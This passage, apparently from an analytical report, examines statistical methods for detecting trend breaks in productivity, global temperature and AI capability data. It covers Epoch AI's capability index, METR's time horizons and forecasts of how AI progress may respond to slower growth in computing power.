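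In *Are We There Yet?*, Van Norden (2005) applied Andrews's test to Canadian labour productivity and used simulations to measure how the delay in detecting a break depends on its size. For example, under the worked example's formula with independent random-walk shocks, reaching 80% power takes three years for a change of 0.60 a year, seven years for 0.40 and 17 years for 0.30.

In the 2010 study, van Norden repeated the test on the Canadian data as originally published, for each quarter from 1976 to 2009. The evidence that productivity growth had declined since 1990 was mixed. A break that was significant in one year's data was often not significant in another's, both because statisticians revised the figures and because later observations changed the result. He advises policymakers to be extremely cautious about claims that a productivity trend has changed. A single significant result near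 the end of a record is best treated as provisional until it still holds after a few more years of data and at least one round of revisions.

### Detecting a surge in global warming

Climate scientists have a similar problem, though with much longer records. The world has warmed steadily since the 1970s, and several very hot years led many researchers to ask whether the warming had sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four records of global surface temperature from 1850 to 2023 for changes in the rate of warming. They found limited evidence of a surge after the 1970s.

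The researchers then calculated that the warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for their method to detect a surge. Many studies of trend breaks leave out this step. The study therefore provides evidence against a very large surge, but not against an increase of, say, 30%. In Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds*, Rebecca Killick, one of the researchers, described this figure as a benchmark for future claims of surges or pauses. A study of technology that finds no lasting rate change should also report the smallest change it could have detected.

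Other researchers soon disputed how long the wait had to be. A 2026 study by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf found a significant acceleration in global warming. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* explains that Foster and Rahmstorf used the same statistical method as the 2024 study but first removed the estimated effects of natural influences on temperature, such as the El Niño cycle in the Pacific. With less noise around the trend, the method could detect a smaller change. Newer data may also explain some of the difference.

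The dispute continues. Robert Lund, one of the statisticians behind the 2024 study, told Live Science that he was still less sure that warming had accelerated. Another scientist in the article accepted that it had, but thought it unclear how much of the last decade's extra warming came from human influence rather than natural variation.

Removing known influences is only as reliable as the estimates of their effects. If an analyst attributes too much of a hot year's warmth to El Niño, she removes part of the trend along with the noise. The final interval should therefore be wider to reflect the uncertainty in the adjustment. Using an independent series with less noise is safer. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that satellite and ocean measurements already show a steady increase in the rate at which the Earth gains heat, since they fluctuate less from year to year than surface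 temperature does.

Both approaches carry over to technology, and Aizcorbe and colleagues used both on chip prices, but few other technologies have records that detailed.

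## Whether AI's faster progress since 2024 is a jump, a new rate or both

AI has a much shorter performance record than American productivity or global temperature, and its surge has not ended, so analysts can only look for a break near the start. Most use data series from Epoch AI and METR. They disagree over whether AI models made a one-off jump, began improving at a faster rate, or did both.

### Eight curves on four measures

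In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures of AI capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score;
- the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

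It fitted eight curves to each measure. They differ in how the rate of progress may change.

| Curve | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One constant rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, with separate levels |
| Piecewise line | Constant, or with one change at a date the software chooses |
| Log-augmented line | Rises, but ever more slowly |
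| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The reasoning split groups models by type rather than release date, so a non-reasoning model from 2025 still belongs to the slower trend line.

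Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One is an ordinary frontier series, which includes only models that set records. Another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turn the records into daily values, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight line keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

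Epoch compared the curves using hindcasts, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. It decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML under all four ways of preparing the data. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Across the other three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Taken at face value, the study's results therefore show both a jump and a faster rate.

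### Weak points in the reasoning split

Epoch chose the split after it had seen the change. An Epoch AI analysis of the ECI had already noted that faster progress roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Ranking curves by forecast error protects against a curve with too many coefficients, but not against one designed by someone who already knew the outcome. The test period was also short. On the ECI, only two reasoning models had set records by the end of 2024, and a line needs at least two points, so the genuine forecasts cover little more than a year.

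Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves performed well on each of the three measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The curves fit the same past data but lead to very different forecasts. With the split, growth continues at its current rate, while with the hyperbolic curve, capability becomes infinite within a finite time.

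None of the eight curves can speed up and then return to its old rate. The piecewise line has at most one break, and Epoch constrained the smoothly bending curves to bend upwards. Epoch could have found a jump without a change of rate, but not a level shift that builds up over several years.

The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, where computers can check answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose answers are harder to check. The three results also overlap because they come from largely the same models and years.

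WeirdML's results could mean that the speed-up is narrow. They might also reflect the benchmark's unusual conditions, which developers have not trained for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. With random-walk noise, one year of data before the break and a year and a half after it, the smallest detectable change under the power formula is 3.6 times the typical yearly shock, so a statistical test would miss most real accelerations.

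### The capabilities index since April 2024

The ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which cautions that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. By September 2026, two years after the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier had advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year since their arrival, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

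Progress has followed a straight line for two years, which is evidence against both the curves with a steadily rising rate and the idea that reasoning brought only a one-off jump. After a jump alone, reasoning models would have improved at the same rate as the others, about 6 points a year.

One of these analyses dates the change to April 2024 and the other to September, but both may describe the same path. Suppose the first reasoning models brought a jump of 3.3 points in September and then improved 8 points a year faster than other models. Extended backwards, the reasoning models' trend line meets the other models' line five months earlier, in April. An analyst who forces the lines to meet would report a bend in April and no jump, while one who fits separate lines would report a jump in September. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain as long as the date of the bend is uncertain.

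The non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year is also a doubtful estimate of how fast AI would have improved without reasoning models. Developers moved researchers and computing power to reasoning models, so non-reasoning models probably improved more slowly than they would have otherwise. Frontier progress is 2.3 times as fast as that rate, but 1.75 to 1.9 times as fast as the frontier's own earlier rate of 8 points a year.

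Epoch AI acknowledges that a single break date is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous. A more basic objection is that an ECI point has no fixed meaning. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as one from 115 to 130. If the scale is uneven, steady progress could appear as a bend in the trend. An uneven scale would have less effect on the gap between reasoning and other models wherever both pass through the same range of scores, so the gap is better evidence of a real change than the bend.

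### METR's doubling times

METR's scale has a more concrete unit. Its researchers give each model a set of software tasks and record how long each task takes skilled humans. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β controls how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

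In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and published doubling times for both.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly rate in natural logs, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 1.29 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.94 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.86 |

Each fit runs to the same recent models, so the rows share data. The rate rises down the table because a later start leaves out more of the slow early years. The rate of 1.29 is too high for the years before 2024 and too low for the years since. A forecaster who quotes one of these doubling times is choosing which years to include, and 2024 became an attractive starting point only after progress had visibly sped up. The new suite also contains only 11 record-setting models, so few points support the 89-day figure.

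The new suite also changed the estimates for existing models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. Although the models had not changed, the estimated doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter, a 26% faster rate.

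METR considers the new suite an improvement and thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 2019 row has the same problem because METR could not rerun the oldest models, so that trend combines their scores on the old suite with newer models' scores on the new one.

### The March 2026 correction and the 16-hour ceiling

On 3 March 2026, METR removed a mistaken penalty from its curve-fitting program. The penalty had made every curve too shallow, which lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. METR (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut is 0.32 doublings, or about a month of progress at the 89-day pace, so it barely affects the slope. Poleg's *Old/New* uses METR's results file, with data to April 2026, and gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

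Errors that multiply every time horizon by the same factor move the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. This helps to explain the results of *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis from November 2026. Counting the humans who failed a task raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people moved them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The re-analysis could not test whether METR's stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and might change the slope.

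The latest points are much less certain than the slope over several years. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra recalls that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That increase implies a doubling every two months. But METR found that the horizon for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when publicly available tasks are excluded, which implies a doubling about every five months. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well explain the gap.

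METR's suite was running out of difficult tasks. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the series and a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. After about two years of fast progress, the series could therefore no longer show a change of slope.

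Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take humans far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The new tasks let the test measure higher levels of capability, but they also change the test again, so an analyst cannot simply add their results to the old series and look for a break in 2026.

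### When the trend bent

Two independent analysts refitted METR's series with a line that could bend once. One estimated that the bend came in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. The bent line scored better than both a straight line and a quadratic on a criterion that penalises extra coefficients. The other analyst re-estimated the bend a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. One in twenty fell at or before the start of 2023.

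These dates come several months before o1-preview, which counts against the view that reasoning models caused the speed-up. Developers may have begun to use more reinforcement learning before any model wrote out long chains of reasoning, which would explain the earlier dates. The second analyst still favoured reasoning as the cause, partly because separate lines for the two kinds of model also fitted well. Epoch AI puts the break in METR's series in October 2024, a month after o1-preview, and estimates that progress became only 40% faster.

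The evidence for a break in spring 2024 depends heavily on two models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, are the only models that set records between the supposed break and o1-preview. GPT-4o's time horizon is especially uncertain. On the same tasks, METR measured it at 9.2 minutes with its old testing software and 6.0 minutes with the replacement.

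The scale also tracks difficulty least well in this range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI models. Difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. AI models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range around 2024, so part of the growth in their horizons may have required little new ability.

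The conversion to minutes cannot be the only cause of the bend, however. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, which happens to smooth out the flat stretch. Its chart is therefore close to a chart of ability.

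Chance is harder to rule out. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, a rate of 1.1, compared with 2.86 in METR's fit since 2024, both in natural logs. Suppose the noise is a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.86, the value Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies for a technology that improves at 1.1 a year. With five years of data before the break and two after it, the rates then differ by about 2.5 standard errors. That exceeds the 1.96 needed if the break date was fixed in advance, but not the roughly 3.2 needed if it was found by searching over dates.

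If the shocks are half as large, the difference is 4.9 standard errors and passes either test. Smaller shocks are plausible, because the horizons lie close to their trend and Farmer and Lafond's line comes from technologies that improved much more slowly. A similar bend in the ECI also makes chance alone a less likely explanation, though many of the same models appear in both series. Dropping a fifth of the models at random does not test whether the break is due to chance, because each trial keeps most of the same shocks. The narrow spread of dates therefore makes the break look more certain than it is.

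### Plateaus and explosions from the same data

Some researchers doubt that the growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the 15 record-setting models in METR's old data. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth measured in hours and minutes starts to slow, is 6 June 2025.

The fit can be checked against later models because a sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The record horizons on either side of the inflection date were 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3, in April) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, in July). The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, so its ceiling must be close to 200 minutes. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same older suite, but the interval reached down to 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and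 the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

METR had published its result for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the preprint, dated February 2026, uses data that end with the previous record. Adding that one model overturned the forecast. This fits METR's reason for not using such curves, which is that the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues also fitted the horizons in minutes, not their logarithms, which gives the few largest values nearly all the weight.

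They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they offer a second model that is harder to refute. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. The first passes its inflection point in November 2024, and the second in June 2026. The model resembles Jones's account of American growth, in which a steady trend is the sum of overlapping level shifts. The 2024 speed-up would then be the steep part of the reasoning curve, and progress would slow unless another breakthrough arrived.

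The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's old suite had reached its ceiling by May, so it can't be used to test this flattening. The ECI was still on a straight line in September, but two or three months of data are too few to rule out a gradual plateau.

Other analysts reach the opposite conclusion from nearly the same data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, using METR's results up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the sigmoid fit. For the 50% horizon, the weights are 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbolic. For an alternative measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, the hyperbolic curve's weight is 0.99. These weights depend strongly on which early models the fit includes, according to the post.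 Data ending in 2025 are thus compatible with a plateau, steady exponential growth and explosive growth, and only the simplest version of the plateau has since failed.

### A possible second speed-up in 2026

Evidence from Anthropic points to another change of rate. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but calls this share very uncertain.

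The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer, unreleased models rule out reading this result as a one-off step from Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the public models alone would still allow that reading. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out the newest of the unreleased models, was 1.7 times.

Mixing release dates with earlier internal test dates can steepen a trend, but a three-month difference would raise the rate over one year by only about 25%, far too little to produce a factor of 1.9. A slow starting period is a more serious worry. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be regression to the mean. METR also notes that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

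Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding does not directly contradict Epoch's straight line, because one developer can speed up while the best score across all developers keeps rising at the same rate. Epoch's frontier also excludes models that only their developer can use.

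Progress looks less dramatic in measurements of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's curve applies to these tasks, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a doubling every five months. The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at only about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though this extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data.

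In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. The internal measurements are evidence that benchmark horizons overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in ordinary research. However, they begin in 2026, so they cannot show whether real work sped up in 2024 or by how much.

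### The slope after the surge

The public record most likely reflects a faster rate of progress since 2024, probably with a small jump when reasoning models arrived. On the ECI, the first change of slope (d₁ in the two-break regression) is about 6 to 8 points a year, though its size is uncertain and its date could be anywhere between the spring and autumn of 2024. The second change, d₂, can't be estimated yet because every model in these series comes from before the end of the surge. In September 2026, the ECI's straight line would look the same whether the frontier was about to keep gaining 14 points a year or slow to 8.

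If METR is right about Anthropic, the second break will also be harder to interpret. AI that speeds up research could keep progress fast after spending growth slows, hiding a slowdown that the end of the surge would otherwise have caused. Without a separate estimate of how much AI was contributing to research at the time, analysts could not conclude from an unchanged slope that the effect of the surge had lasted. The evidence behind the only detailed estimate so far is mostly confidential.

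## What past surges can say about AI doubling times once spending slows

To predict how AI will progress after its surge, an analyst could count how past surges ended. Suppose she picks eight surges based on their spending, so that hindsight doesn't affect the choice, and runs the same break test on each. The test finds a lasting rate change in two. Because the test makes errors, the true share of surges that permanently change the rate of progress could differ from 25%.

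### Correcting the count

Say the test has 40% power and a 10% false positive rate. If s is the true share of lasting rate changes, the test will flag 40% of those surges and 10% of the others:

share flagged = 0.40 · s + 0.10 · (1 − s)

Solving for s gives

s = (share flagged − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10)

With a quarter of the cases flagged, s, the estimated share of surges that really changed the rate, is 0.15/0.30, or 50%, twice the share flagged. As a check, if four of the eight surges had really changed the rate, the test would on average detect 1.6 of them and wrongly flag 0.4 of the other four, for a total of two flagged cases.

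Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to HIV among pregnant participants in an East African health survey. Twelve of 225 rapid tests (5.3%) were positive, but the test's false positive rate was about 3% in a validation study. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the false positive rate comes from only 32 uninfected people.

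An estimate from eight surges is much less precise than one from 225 patients. The 95% interval for two out of eight runs from about 3% to 65%. The formula converts those ends to −23% and 184%, and since a share must lie between 0 and 100%, the corrected range covers every possible value. Even the extremes fit the data fairly well. The test would flag two or more of eight surges about 19% of the time if no surge ever changed the rate for good, and two or fewer about 32% of the time if every surge did.

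The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the share from the eight cases. If she starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the results narrow her 95% range only from 2.5%–97.5% to about 4%–97%. To estimate the share to within 25 percentage points either way, she would need about 130 surges.

She also has to know the test's error rates, and small changes in them change the corrected share a lot. With 30% power instead of 40%, the share is 75%, and with 60% power it is 30%. In Doornik's simulations, one test had a false positive rate of 24% on random walks with correlated changes, which would lower the corrected share to 6%. For a second break in a random walk, the power of his tests was barely above their false positive rate, so the formula's denominator is close to zero and adding more cases will not help. Power also varies across surges because some records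 are longer and less noisy than others, so a single correction for all eight is only a rough average.

### Pooling slopes instead of labels

Classifying each past surge only by whether it led to a lasting rate change discards much of the information. If progress ran 80% faster after one surge and 40% faster after another, the two could get opposite labels even though the estimates are well within each other's error. It is better to record an estimated slope and standard error for each surge and pool them in a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true slopes differ between surges but scatter around a common average.

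The table shows an invented example. For each surge, the analyst estimates the rate of progress after the surge divided by the rate before it, so 1 means a return to the old rate. Every estimate has a standard error of 0.4, about what five years of post-surge data gave in the earlier example with random-walk noise.

| Surge | Estimated ratio | Label from a 5% test | Ratio after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
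| A | 0.7 | No change found | 1.1 |
| B | 0.9 | No change found | 1.2 |
| C | 1.0 | No change found | 1.2 |
| D | 1.1 | No change found | 1.2 |
| E | 1.2 | No change found | 1.3 |
| F | 1.4 | No change found | 1.3 |
| G | 1.8 | Lasting rate change | 1.4 |
| H | 2.1 | Lasting rate change | 1.5 |

The average ratio is 1.28. The eight estimates have a variance of 0.22, but noise alone would produce 0.16, so the true ratios differ with a variance of only about 0.06, a standard deviation of 0.25. Most of the difference between A and H is therefore probably noise. The model moves each estimate towards the average, keeping about 28% of its distance from it, which is the share of the variance not due to noise. After this adjustment, the estimates no longer divide into two rate changes and six level shifts, and each of the eight surges may have left a slightly faster rate of progress.

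The average ratio has a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 1.60. The range for a ninth surge is wider, about 0.7 to 1.9, because that surge will have its own true ratio. This range is still too narrow because it treats the spread between surges as known, while the eight estimates are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0 to about 0.9.

With real data, surges with longer, less noisy records would get more weight. Surges from the same boom would need a shared term in the model, because the eight cases may contain only four or five independent events. Pooling does not correct a biased choice of cases, so if the analyst had picked surges whose curves had visibly flattened, the average ratio would be too low.

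### Which quantity to carry over to AI

To forecast AI progress from past surges, an analyst could use the pooled ratio, the size of the gain (measured in doublings above the old trend), or how strongly progress responded to spending growth. These choices lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubled 1.6 times a year before 2024 and doubles four times a year during a surge from 2024 through 2027. These rates are close to those in METR's data. Suppose also that computing power triples each year of the surge, or 1.6 doublings, and grows by 50% a year afterwards, or 0.58 doublings.

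| What carries over | Value taken from history | Doubling time after 2027 | Growth over the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of later to earlier slope | 1.28 | 5.9 months | 1,200-fold |
| Gain above the old trend | 3 doublings | 43 months | 2.6-fold |
| Response to input growth | Progress proportional to growth in computing power | 8.2 months | 160-fold |

The gain in doublings transfers worst to AI. By the end of 2027 AI would be 9.6 doublings above its old trend, so a forecast that it will end up three doublings above would require progress to almost stop for five years. Earlier technologies gained only a few doublings because they improved slowly, and there is no reason to expect a fast one to gain the same number. The ratio avoids this problem but doesn't account for spending. Under the idea-production equation, the later rate depends on later spending, so a pooled ratio mostly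 reflects how funding ran out in the cases in the pool.

Estimating the response to input growth has the best theoretical support and lets the forecaster state the spending path she expects. It also requires the most data, since every case needs figures for both spending and performance after the surge. She could add spending growth to the hierarchical model as an explanatory variable, though eight cases would give only an imprecise estimate of its effect.

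AI also differs from most technologies with long records in ways that affect every row of the table. Extra money pays for research, as it does in the chip industry, but also for bigger training runs, which improve the product directly. AI's inputs have been tripling every year, so a slowdown should affect progress much sooner than it would in chips, and growth that fast cannot continue for as long. A flat budget still buys more computing power each year, because the performance per dollar of the best data-centre chips improves by about 36% a year, according to the estimate used in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). Unlike milk or solar panels, AI systems can also do part of the research on their successors.

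### A forecast from computing power

Whitfill and colleagues leave past surges aside and estimate the response from AI's own record. Their argument of November 2025 has four steps.

1. METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, A · C, where C is the computing power used for training and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then growth of horizon = γ · (growth of C + growth of A).
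2. A follows the idea-production equation, with the computing power spent on experiments as the only research input. Its long-run growth is therefore λ/β times the growth of that input.
3. Training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, so both grow at the same rate as the total. This gives growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates. That is possible only if γ was constant too.

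If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon. In the paper's data for OpenAI, computing power and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier linking the two rates, γ · (1 + λ/β), was close to 1.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two openly available families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened a little at the highest amounts of compute, perhaps because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text.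 Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The check supports step 1 but does not test steps 2 and 3. It holds the algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if developers had less computing power for experiments. Both families predate the spread of reasoning models, so the check covers little of the reinforcement learning that developers have relied on since. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and METR's direct tests of Llama were less careful than its usual tests.

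Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate. In the forecast, computing power stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, the date from the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because the slowdown affects only future progress, and they require more of it.

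Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. With only two families and some flattening, they do not regard their evidence as decisive, and they note that it could not distinguish their theory from others in which γ is constant. They tried several changes to their assumptions:

- When human researchers also contribute to algorithms, and their number keeps growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
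- When γ may fall as models get bigger, the fit improves slightly and one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. If returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecast therefore understates the delay.
- The implied pace of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, close to an independent estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

They also assume that progress adjusts at once to slower compute growth. With λ at 1, algorithms get halfway through their adjustment in about seven months when compute grows 3.5-fold a year, but in about 20 months when it grows 50% a year. Progress would therefore stay above its long-run rate for some time after a slowdown, making the delays somewhat shorter than forecast.

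### The 2024 break and the forecast

Step 4 requires a constant horizon trend, but in METR's January 2026 data horizons have grown about two and a half times as fast since 2024 as before. Growth in computing power did not speed up to match. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, according to its finance chief's figures in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026). That is in line with the steady trend that Whitfill and colleagues found going back to 2018.

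If compute kept growing at its old pace, the multiplier rose from about 1 to about 2.5. With compute growing by 50% a year, the doubling time would be about eight months if the multiplier stays at 2.5 and more than 20 months if it returns to 1.

The right multiplier depends on why progress sped up. Developers may have moved a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, where each extra unit added more capability. That share cannot rise forever, so the multiplier would fall back to about 1, leaving a level shift. Or the new training methods may have permanently raised the return to compute. Neither the Llama and Qwen models nor a total for computing power that combines all its uses can show which explanation is right.

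AI's current level already makes the forecast's 2033 date for month-long tasks doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach that level in spring 2028, or in autumn 2028 if we start from the seven hours METR measured without public tasks. Most of that growth would come before the forecast slowdown begins. The main remaining doubt is whether benchmark horizons this long reflect what AI can do in ordinary research.

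### Whether algorithms slow down with compute

About half of the forecast relies on the claim that algorithmic progress depends on computing power. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues quote, about 51% of horizon growth comes directly from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found a similar split in experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Training compute accounted for about 56% of the reduction in the time people needed for the tasks, and everything else, including users' growing skill, for 44%.

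If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only a little over a quarter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a larger slowdown. If most efficiency gains come from methods that help only at large scale, limits on compute would make those methods harder to discover and less useful, and algorithmic progress could slow substantially. This is evidence that the horizon's growth would slow in proportion to the growth of compute, but it comes from the initial training of language models and may not hold for reinforcement learning.

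The forecast also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until AI can drive progress without more computing power, if that ever happens. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR attributes most of a recent speed-up there to AI, which suggests that AI's contribution is already affecting the pace at one developer.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI research could accelerate by itself with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. Both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute, have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

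Tadepalli estimates how many doublings of capability and of efficiency result from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Both numbers have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of ten.

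Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, progress with fixed computing power would instead gradually fall to zero. Their model assumes research is limited only by experiments or training runs, while Tadepalli's counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. The 49% is therefore too high as a forecast if experiments matter much, and the 2033 date is too late if AI labour matters much.

### Larger spending plans

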